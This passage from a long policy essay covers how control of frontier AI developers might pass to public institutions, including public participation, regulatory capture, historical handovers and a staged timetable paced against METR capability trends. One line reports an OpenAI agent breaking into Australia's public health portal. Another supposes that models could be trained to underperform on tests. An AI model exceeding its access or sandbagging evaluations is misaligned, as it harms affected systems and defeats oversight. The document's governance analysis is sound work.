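Three developers have run exercises of their own, and in each case the company kept the final decision.

| Exercise | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model, and later one new principle for Claude |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototype methods and a small internal team |
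| Meta's Community Forums (2022–2024) | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, then more than 1,000 in each of two forums on generative AI | Advice to the company |

Anthropic's exercise went furthest technically. The company already trained its models on a written list of principles it called a constitution. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's suggestions. Researchers turned the popular ones into a second constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. The model they trained on it did as well on language and mathematics tests as a model trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less social bias.

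The public's version therefore did not reduce performance, at least in a small model. In 2024 Anthropic took one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, and added it to Claude's constitution. The company replaced that constitution in January 2026 without involving the public. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new one, with help from some outside experts and Claude itself.

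OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it also surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, then changed some passages of its published rules and declined to change others. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. She designs assemblies for a living, but the programme's total cost of $1 million supports her judgement.

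Meta ran its forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants in the first forum discussed bullying in virtual reality, and those in later ones discussed matters such as what chatbots should disclose to users. Landemore credits the forums with showing that thousands of strangers in different countries can hold a structured discussion online, but doesn't name any rule that Meta changed because of them.

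Mushkani and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites the public to take part but gives it no real power. The label seems harsh for experiments that were open about being experiments. It would fit better if a company now cited those experiments as proof that the public governs its models. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers milestones, called Democracy Levels, for judging such efforts. A developer could move up the levels considerably by promising beforehand to adopt an assembly's decision on one defined question, such as when its models should report a user to the police.

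### Dividing the work

No candidate has enough authority, knowledge and independence to do everything, but the work comes in stages. *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* (Elster, 2015) divides constitution-making into convening an assembly, selecting its members, drafting the text, adopting it and, in some cases, ratifying it, and different bodies often handle these stages. According to *Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, Gargarella and colleagues), elected assemblies have made every genuine modern constitution except France's of 1958, but unelected groups often prepared the text.

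| Process | Who set the task? | Who drafted? | Who had the last word? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–2018 | Parliament | An assembly chosen by lot made proposals, and politicians wrote the text | Voters | Approved |
| Iceland, 2010–2013 | Parliament | 25 people from outside parliament | Parliament | Lapsed |
| Chile, 2019–2022 | Political parties, then voters | An elected convention | Voters | Rejected |
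| Chile, 2022–2023 | Congress | Appointed experts, then an elected council | Voters | Rejected |

Four cases can't prove that one arrangement is best, and Ireland was changing a single clause while the others were replacing whole constitutions. That difference may explain the outcomes better than the choice of bodies does. The cases still suggest giving an AI assembly a few well-defined questions and leaving the rest of the statute to legislative drafters.

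In the United States, Congress could set the questions and a deadline. Experts would prepare options and estimate the effects of each. For the hospital model, they might calculate how many break-ins to expect if its filters fail one time in 50. A citizens' assembly would decide how many break-ins were too many, given the model's benefits, and who should compensate the victims. Lawyers would turn the assembly's decisions into a bill, and Congress would vote on it without amendments.

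Congress has accepted a similar restriction before. Members could rarely agree to close military bases because each wanted to protect the ones at home. So a 1990 law had an independent commission draw up a single list of bases to close. The president had to accept or reject the whole list, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days, which it never did. An AI bill would be harder to protect from amendments, since Congress would have to vote to create an agency with new powers, and either chamber could change its own rules to allow amendments.

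Whoever sets the questions would keep a good deal of influence. If Congress asked only how developers should report incidents, the assembly could not easily recommend a power to stop a release. One remedy is to let the assembly add a question by a large majority, such as two-thirds.

The international version could start smaller than Landemore's. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) described a design in which regional panels of citizens meet before a summit and send delegates to it. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposed building public participation into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. Governments would still negotiate any agreement, with the citizens' recommendations published beside it. The world has no electorate to vote in the final referendum, so national institutions would have to ratify the text.

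## How can a transition leave the same elites in charge, and what prevents it?

A handover can move every formal power to a new institution and still leave much the same people making the decisions. One way this happens is capture, where an overseer serves those it oversees instead of the public. Entrenchment, which makes a group's power hard to remove later, can then make the result permanent. Neither requires bribery. An honest regulator who learned the job at an AI developer, relies on its reports and may want to work there again will probably see many questions as the developer does.

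### Choosing the first overseers

Whoever founds an institution usually picks the first people to run it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are doing this for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set testing standards and certify auditors. In September 2026 Wallstreetcn, relaying a story from The Information, reported that the companies' working group had discussed several possible leaders: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who was Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached some of these people, and it may have since dropped others.

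Prabhakar and Rice have both run large public organisations, but they would need help to judge a technical dispute about a model. Barnes and Christiano could judge it themselves, but both have conflicts of interest. Barnes's organisation, METR, works inside Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' permission, and the authority might certify organisations like it. Christiano sits on a board that can remove OpenAI's directors, so he would advise on standards that a company he helps govern must meet. Krishnan used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which funds the campaign for lighter rules. People with expertise in AI often have conflicts of interest, because the companies have been the main place to learn how frontier models work.

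Drug regulation offers some evidence about which conflicts matter most. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined more than 15,000 votes by outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration. Experts with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to favour that company, while those with ties to many companies showed no such bias. By that pattern, Barnes's dealings with several developers are less worrying than Christiano's seat at one. But Christiano's seat exists to restrain OpenAI, which makes it quite different from a consulting fee, and he could stay out of any decision about the company. The bigger problem is that three companies are choosing the people who will set their standards. A public body could choose from the same list and get the same expertise.

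### Choosing their successors

Founders lose influence over time if someone else appoints the later overseers. When overseers choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, the founders' outlook can last for decades.

Many English towns once had councils that filled their own vacancies. In Leicester, a Tory council kept its opponents out for generations and spent the town's money on a parliamentary election in 1826. In 1835 Parliament gave 178 boroughs elected councils, and reformers won nearly every seat at Leicester's first election. The old system had protected councillors from interference by ministers, which is a good reason for letting a body choose its own members, but it had also protected them from the townspeople. An AI overseer could keep some protection from political interference by choosing half its new members and letting an outside body choose the rest.

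### Jobs and information

Staff who move between government and industry can take loyalties with them as well as knowledge. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the founders of the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act. Two experts independently raised this case with Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

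The prospect of an industry job can influence officials before they leave government. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a move to industry doesn't prove that an official favored it while in office. In 2014 David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more US bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, perhaps because banks then needed people who understood the rules.

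A company can also influence its overseer by controlling what the overseer knows. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a system that could push the plane's nose down, and the manuals for airline pilots left the system out. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

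AI regulators are exposed to the same problem. OpenAI is helping to plan an authority that would write the industry's reporting rules. In August 2026, the company learned that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a list of incidents published with its own reporting protocol.

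*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that, unlike in most global scientific problems, the industry that might be regulated controls the data and pays for much of the research. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but people outside an AI developer can study its unreleased models only if the developer allows it or a law requires it.

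Private regulators could add a financial conflict of interest. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. Competition might make these regulators quicker and more inventive than an agency, but they would have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them, as would the similar private verifiers in two of the bills before Congress. Jack Clark's role as a co-founder of Anthropic doesn't justify dismissing the proposal, but it is a reason to ask who would license the regulators and how readily the government would revoke a licence.

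### Standards that only large companies can afford

In 2007 Mattel recalled large numbers of toys, some coated in lead paint. The next year, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. Mattel could spread the cost of a test over thousands of identical dolls, but a carpenter who sold 50 wooden trains could not. In 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's own laboratories to do the testing, under an exception for laboratories shielded from company pressure. Congress eased the rules for very small manufacturers in 2011, after they campaigned against the cost.

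*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that dominant technology companies promote standards based on their internal practices, knowing that rivals with different designs or less money will struggle to comply. One economist told Wei and colleagues that this worry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." The worry matters more for developers of open models. Wallstreetcn reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the Standards Authority's first round of evaluations but could come under its standards later. They would then have to meet rules they did not help write.

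Poorer countries may face the same difficulty. In 2001 World Bank economists estimated that a strict European limit on a mould poison in food would cost African exporters about $670 million a year and prevent only one or two deaths per billion people. Later research found little effect on groundnut exports, so the damage was probably smaller than estimated. Görgen objects that governments of the Global South were absent when American companies and officials settled the latest AI rules. A Kenyan developer could lose foreign customers if those customers required a certificate and the nearest approved auditor was in California.

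### Why early winners may stop halfway

People who gain early from a reform can become its most effective opponents. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) found this pattern in the former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia. Voters there often removed the reformers, but their successors mostly kept the reforms. Economists had expected workers and pensioners, who suffered first, to vote the reformers out and reverse the change, so they had advised governments to shield reformers from voters.

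More often the obstacles came from people who had already gained from the early reforms. Suppose a government frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil at $20 a tonne when the world price is $100. A manager who can buy at home and sell abroad makes $80 on each tonne. That manager supports free trade but will fight the next step, freeing domestic prices, because it would end the profit. Bankers, local officials and new owners of state companies had similar reasons to want reform to stop partway. The losses were spread across the whole population, so each person had less reason to organise.

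Hellman grouped the countries by how far they had reformed. In the table, inequality is the average rise in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, between 1987–88 and 1993–94. Output is the average fall in GDP from 1989 to 1994.

| Extent of reform | Rise in inequality | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18% | 19% |
| Fairly high | 43% | 35% |
| Fairly low | 53% | 43% |
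| Slow | 30% | 28% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures. In Russia, the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points. Reform went further in countries with more political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and broader governing coalitions (0.72). Hellman thinks that including the losers in politics restrained the winners.

He acknowledges that these figures cannot prove cause. The advanced reformers included Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, whose closeness to Western markets and hopes of joining the European Union could have encouraged both democracy and reform. Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested the competing theories on 25 post-communist countries. High unemployment did not threaten reforms, and democracies did at least as well as other governments. But he found no way to measure the winners' influence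 directly. The evidence that angry voters weren't the main danger is therefore stronger than the evidence that early winners were.

### Russia sells its companies

Russia's privatisation shows how insiders can gain control of assets that a government says it is giving to everyone. Between 1992 and 1994, the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Under one popular option, a company's workers and managers could first buy 51% of it for 1.7 times its book value, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. The price was very low because book values had not kept up with inflation. Voucher holders could usually bid for another 29%.

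The government accepted these terms because the managers could otherwise have blocked the sales. Anders Åslund, who advised it, recalled in The Moscow Times (2010) that managers of the large state companies ended up with a fifth of the shares and employees with about 40%. NCEO (1995), an American employee-ownership group, estimated that managers rarely held more than 10%. Either way, managers had far more influence than their shares alone gave them, because workers held theirs individually and depended on the managers for their jobs.

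Estonia sometimes sold a controlling stake to one investor before offering the remaining shares for vouchers. This at least made the choice of controller explicit, whereas in Russia control often stayed with the managers by default. World Bank evaluators later thought the bank should have promoted the Estonian method more widely.

Russia then sold stakes in some of its best-known companies through a scheme called loans for shares. In late 1995, selected businessmen lent the government about $800 million and received shares in 12 companies as security. The government did not repay the loans by September 1996, so the lenders could sell the shares, and usually sold them to themselves. *“Loans for Shares” Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes an auction of an oil company's shares in the Siberian town of Surgut, which the company's own pension fund won on a day when the local airport had mysteriously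 closed.

The auction of 51% of the oil company Sibneft had two bidders, and each guaranteed the other's bid. The winners offered $100.3 million and the losers $100.1 million. The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* reported that officials disqualified a rival bank for submitting its application 24 minutes late and did not let foreigners bid.

The table compares what the state eventually received for five stakes with their stock market value in October 1995, using Treisman's estimates.

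| Company | Stake | Who won it? | State received | Market value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Outside businessmen | $230 million | $264 million | 13% |
| Sibneft | 51% | Outside businessmen | $107 million | $128 million | 16% |
| Yukos | 45% | Outside businessmen | $160 million | $291 million | 45% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | Existing management | $88 million | $288 million | 69% |
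| LUKoil | 5% | Existing management | $41 million | $383 million | 89% |

Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks the scheme otherwise deserves a better reputation. State companies in other emerging markets sold their shares at an average discount of about 34%. Investors also expected the Communists to win the 1996 election and cancel the sales. The stakes made up at most a tenth of Russia's stock market, and the outside businessmen later ran their companies better than the state or the old managers did. Soviet-era managers got the largest discounts, and they had also lobbied successfully to keep most of the 43 companies on the original list out of the scheme. Vladimir Potanin, whose firm bought the Norilsk stake, made a similar defence in The Moscow Times (2012), saying the economy would have suffered if those managers had stayed.

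One weakness of Treisman's comparison is that an open auction with foreign bidders might have raised more, even though market prices were low partly because of political risk. The design also gave the lenders a strong reason to help re-elect President Yeltsin, because they would own the shares only if the sales survived the election. Few Russians thought the owners had acquired their companies fairly, so a later president could turn on them with little public opposition. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos, and the state later took over most of the company's assets.

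Partial control of AI could create early winners too. Under the White House Accord, developers hire their own auditors, who report to a committee of the developer's directors. If a public agency took over the testing, an auditing firm with several large developers as clients would lose business, the developers would lose their choice of auditor, and officials would lose the freedom to intervene privately, case by case. All three groups could sincerely support the accord and still oppose a law to replace it. This is only a prediction from Hellman's theory, because the accord is too new to test it.

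### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of AI policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers counted a policy as captured only if industry influence had produced a result against the public interest. Most of the experts did not think US policy had reached that point. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that kept out competitors.

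Interviewees described agenda-setting more often than any other form of influence, in 15 interviews. A company can set the agenda by persuading officials that regulation would let China win, or by steering a debate about who should hold power towards technical details it knows best. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in ten. The sample was small and not random, so these figures show what informed people noticed rather than how common each practice was.

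In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles about AI regulation and sorted them into 27 types. Ten of the 249 were cases of people moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States. Four of the ten officials or former officials had owned part of a company while in public office.

The catalogue is useful, but the total is a poor measure of how much capture there is, which Birhane and colleagues did not set out to measure. They drew 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had already selected as relevant. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those, compared with 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 articles their first lists of mechanisms had nothing in common, though they settled the differences by discussion.

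Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments that people and organisations had sent to US agencies about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Businesses should have supplied the most evidence if they were overwhelming regulators with technical material, so Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of capture. Companies may not need them, though, because they can make their case in private meetings.

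Companies' influence over academic research is harder to see. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by big tech companies attract more citations and are more insular than others. A regulator that consults the best-known research will therefore read many papers funded by the companies it regulates, though that funding doesn't make the papers wrong.

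A regulator that is fully independent of AI developers can still be captured by other private interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central agency would also attract other groups with a stake in the status quo. Lawyers or accountants, for example, might press it to ban safe systems that threaten their work.

### Safeguards that have some evidence behind them

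The best evidence is about who pays the inspector, and it comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payments alone. The accord's rule that each AI developer hires its own auditor closely resembles the system that failed in Gujarat.

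A compulsory levy on developers could pay for such a fund, but they may still bargain over it. American drug companies have paid compulsory fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. A permanent levy would give developers fewer chances to ask for something in return.

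Splitting the power to appoint members prevents one person or party from filling an institution with allies. Italy's president, parliament and senior judges each choose five members of its Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court struck down a law that protected Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi from prosecution. But parliament has sometimes left its seats on the court empty for more than a year because the parties could not agree. An American agency could not fully copy this design because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress may not appoint members of a body that enforces the law.

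There is weaker evidence for cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking certain jobs. The patent study shows why a gap between jobs might help, but it didn't test whether it does. US law bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but they can still join a company immediately and advise its lobbyists.

Selection by lot makes it hard to know in advance whom to influence. From 1268 until 1797, Venice chose its head of state through alternating rounds of voting and drawing lots, which helped prevent any one family from taking over. But for most of that time, only nobles could take part. Lotteries that select citizens' assemblies or assign AI auditors are likewise only as open as their eligibility lists.

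Most American states fund an advocate to argue the public's side before regulators in disputes over electricity and gas prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in states with such advocates allowed electricity companies lower returns. A public advocate on AI could challenge a developer's safety evidence on behalf of people who have no lobbyists, such as the hospital patients in the earlier example. This would also follow Hellman's advice to give those who bear the costs a say.

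Open records help outsiders notice capture but do less to stop it. The European Commission registers its senior officials' meetings, which allowed campaigners to show that 77% of the meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and one described dinners that stretched the limits on gifts.

Expiry dates make lawmakers reconsider an arrangement that its beneficiaries would prefer to leave alone. Texas has set them for its agencies since 1977 and has abolished dozens of those agencies. But a company can eliminate a good regulator by blocking the vote to renew it. An expiry date is therefore safer on an exemption or a temporary scheme, such as the accord, than on the overseer.

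| Safeguard | Main cost | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | Developers pass some of it on to customers | Lobby lawmakers to cap the rate |
| Split appointments | Vacancies and deadlock | Trade seats between allies |
| Cooling-off periods | Fewer good recruits | Advise in private instead of lobbying |
| Selection by lot | Members need time to learn | Control the list of candidates or the briefings |
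| Public advocate | Another budget, and slower decisions | Cut the budget or appoint a friend of industry |
| Open records | Less frank advice, and some risk to secrets | Move the discussion to dinners and phone calls |
| Expiry dates | Uncertainty and repeated lobbying | Renew without a proper review |

### Could safeguards make an overseer weak?

An overseer that excludes everyone with a connection to AI companies may not understand what it oversees. von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, notes that regulators already struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought few credible leaders on AI policy both had no ties to industry and would not want a job there later.

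Rules against conflicts of interest can make expert panels hard to fill. In 2007 Congress limited how often the US Food and Drug Administration could let experts with such conflicts serve on its advisory panels. The agency then had trouble filling some panels, and Congress removed the limit in 2012. Safeguards can also slow decisions. An AI regulator that had to wait for a split appointment, a public advocate's reply and a randomly chosen panel might act too late to stop a dangerous release.

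The objection is a good reason to apply different rules to people who advise and people who decide. For the model that sometimes helps intruders break into hospital networks, an evaluator who had worked for its developer could disclose that connection and then explain to a panel how the filters fail. People without such ties would decide whether to allow the release. They could still misunderstand the evidence, so the panel would need its own technical staff to question the evaluator.

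A regulator can reduce the harm that cooling-off periods do to recruitment by paying former staff during them. Thomas's plan for an industry regulator assumed 200 engineers at about $1 million a year each. If a tenth left each year and the regulator paid their salaries during a one-year ban on working for developers, it would spend about $20 million a year, or 10% of its payroll.

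## In what order could control move, and how long would it take?

A new overseer would need time to learn how a developer works before taking charge of its models, so it could receive its powers in stages, starting with those that are easiest to reverse and that teach it the most. The five stages below are an illustration, and a legislature could stop at any of them.

### Five stages

The first step would be to require developers to tell a public office what they are training, what their tests found and what went wrong. This needs a law with penalties and an office that can keep that information confidential. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours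 if someone is in imminent danger. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

An office that only reads reports can't tell what a developer left out. Inspectors should therefore follow on a fixed date, or sooner if a developer files a late or false report. Vague reports are also a reason to send inspectors early, because waiting for better ones would reward developers for being vague.

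Resident inspectors need a legal right of entry, security clearances and secure storage for what they learn. The assessors who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could fill some of the posts, and their experience shows what the law would have to fix. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. That concern is fair, but outsiders can't check a conclusion without the evidence. Inspectors working under a statute could give the regulator the full report and publish a shorter version.

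The inspectors would show they were ready for the next stage by following one or two models from training to release and finding problems that later tests confirmed. If a developer shut them out, a court could order it to let them in. If the inspectors missed something serious, the regulator should replace them rather than abandon inspection.

The regulator would next gain the power to delay a release, perhaps for 30 days at a time and with written reasons. It would need a published standard, staff who can decide within days and a court that can hear an appeal just as fast. For the first time, someone outside the company could hold back the model that sometimes helps intruders break into hospital networks. A delay order should also cover the company's own use of the model, since an unreleased model can still do damage.

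A regulator with this power might delay everything or nothing. Courts could lift any delay that lacked evidence, and inspectors could have the right to publish their disagreement with a decision not to delay.

If a company obeyed the new institution's orders, the institution could reasonably take no further control. If the company defied an order or kept evading them, the institution would take the power to appoint and dismiss directors. That would require shares with the right to elect directors, competent people willing to serve, and enough staff support to avoid a repeat of OpenAI's crisis in 2023. The institution could start with two board seats, so that its directors learned the business before they controlled it. If employees began leaving in large numbers, it could go back to delaying releases, which doesn't depend on their goodwill.

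Custody of model weights and computing power comes last because mistakes there are the hardest to undo. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, and a government that held both the model and the army is what worries Forethought. The transfer might happen if the new directors found that the company could not keep a dangerous model secure. The custodian would need protected data centres, engineers to run them and a way to keep serving customers who depend on the model.

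No single official should be able to unlock the weights. The internet's naming system has a similar safeguard for its master signing key. It assigns seven people to each of two sites, and at least three of them must attend before anyone can use the key. Weights are harder to protect this way because servers use them all day, while the naming system's key is needed only a few times a year. If the custodian's security proved worse than the developer's, the weights should stay with the developer under guard.

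### One transfer or several

Transferring control all at once has an advantage over doing it in stages, because people who gain from the early stages get no chance to block the later ones. American regulators do something like this with failing banks, often closing one on a Friday and having it open again by Monday. They have done it hundreds of times, with clear legal powers, their own money and often a buyer already lined up.

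Without preparation, a sudden transfer can go badly. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system in one weekend. Up to 1.9 million of them could not get into their accounts, and the bank took until December to restore normal service. A law firm that reviewed the failure for TSB's board criticised the decision to move nearly everyone at once.

Safety work at an AI developer could break in a similar way. Much of it depends on monitoring software and staff who know which alarms to take seriously. A new owner who changed the passwords, cloud contracts and reporting lines in a weekend might switch off a monitor without noticing. Barnett and Scher oppose a US national AI project, but they ask which existing practices, including safety teams and model evaluations, such a project should inherit. They recommend improving these practices now so that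 any project inherits better versions.

Moving control in stages avoids some of this risk, but somebody has to decide when each stage begins. The simplest method is to set the dates in advance. The United States gave up the Panama Canal this way, under a treaty that took effect in October 1979. At first, a commission whose board had five Americans and four Panamanians ran the canal. A Panamanian replaced the American administrator in 1990, and Panama took full control on the last day of 1999. The timetable held even though the United States invaded Panama in December 1989. It gave Panamanians 20 years to learn the senior jobs, which is far longer than many people expect to have with AI.

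Powers could instead depend on what models can do. Under a comparable rule, US bank regulators must impose tighter limits on a bank as its capital falls. Once capital drops to 2% of assets, they generally have to take over the bank within 90 days. Congress's auditors found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble.

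AI measurements can arrive late too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results may come some time after a model's release, and that METR may skip some models. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a system that has changed since the test. A developer might train its model to do badly on a test if a good result would reduce the company's control.

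Incidents build political support, as thalidomide did, but using them as a trigger means waiting for something bad to happen and gives developers another reason to keep quiet about accidents.

The safest combination is probably to start the first three stages by fixed dates, or earlier if a capability emerges or an incident occurs, but never later. The last two powers would be ready by a fixed date but used only if a company's conduct justified it.

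### Why stages stall

Under Hassabis's plan, review of models would be voluntary at first, then required for sale in the United States once the process had been shown to work. But somebody would have to decide when that point had been reached, and developers could keep arguing that the process was still unproven.

A weak first law can also use up lawmakers' interest in the subject. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft bill would do this and prevent stronger regulation at a time when the chance of passing it seemed unusually good.

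Congress could reduce both problems by writing all five stages into one statute and letting each begin on schedule unless lawmakers voted to stop it. Opponents, who now only have to prevent a vote, would then have to win one. But a bill containing all five stages would be much harder to pass than one that only required reports.

### How much AI might change in the meantime

METR measures AI progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

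*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If the trend continues, doubling every 3.6 months, an 18-month start-up period like the one in the SAFE AI Act would contain five doublings, or 32-fold growth. The table shows the same calculation for an illustrative timetable of the five stages. Its last column uses the slower doubling time of seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

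| Months after a law passes | What would be in place | Growth in task length | From 27 hours to | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compulsory information | 1.2-fold | 33 hours | 1.1-fold |
| 3 | Resident inspectors | 1.8-fold | 48 hours | 1.3-fold |
| 6 | Power to delay a release | 3.2-fold | 86 hours | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | Power to appoint and dismiss, in reserve | 10-fold | 7 working weeks | 3.3-fold |
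| 18 | Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures | 32-fold | 5 working months | 6-fold |
| 24 | Custody, in reserve | 100-fold | 16 working months | 11-fold |
| 30 | A handover as slow as internet naming | 320-fold | More than 4 working years | 20-fold |

The staged timetable is optimistic because it depends on the regulator recruiting people and writing its first rules before Congress has finished debating the bill. The debate also takes time. Truman waited ten months for the atomic energy law he had requested. If this bill took as long, the trend would bring almost sevenfold growth before the first stage began.

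Whichever doubling time is right, it makes sense to first give a regulator a basic power to delay releases, then improve its tests. A regulator that spent 18 months perfecting its tests for models that can do about three days' work might then have to judge models that can do five months' work.

### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

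A small error in the doubling time compounds over a long handover. If the true doubling time were 10% longer than METR's estimate, task length would grow about 190-fold in 30 months instead of 320-fold. The longest tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

A task that takes 32 times as long is not 32 times as difficult, let alone 32 times as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

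The most serious challenge comes from data on companies' own use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google, all for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For September 1, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work (about 12 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

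Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will be running whole research projects in 18 months, but it is less reassuring about hacking. Breaking into a hospital network resembles METR's tasks in that the attacker can tell whether it worked. The attacker also doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time.

Progress could also get faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. A timetable should therefore allow for progress that is faster or slower than the trend, which is another reason to let tests or incidents bring a stage forward.

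### Dangers during the handover

Companies may rush out models before a rule takes effect. In 2003, the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael similarly found that North Carolina landowners with endangered woodpeckers nearby tended to cut their pines early, before the birds could move in and bring restrictions on logging. Lawmakers can remove the incentive by applying a new rule to models already on sale as well as to later ones.

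Key staff may leave during a handover. When US regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, they offered employees one and a half times their salary to stay for 45 days. An AI handover would need to keep people much longer. If 500 essential staff each earned $1 million a year, paying them an extra 50% for a year would cost $250 million, which is small compared with the value of the companies. Money won't keep researchers who think the handover is a mistake, so they should hear about the plan early and have a chance to criticise it.

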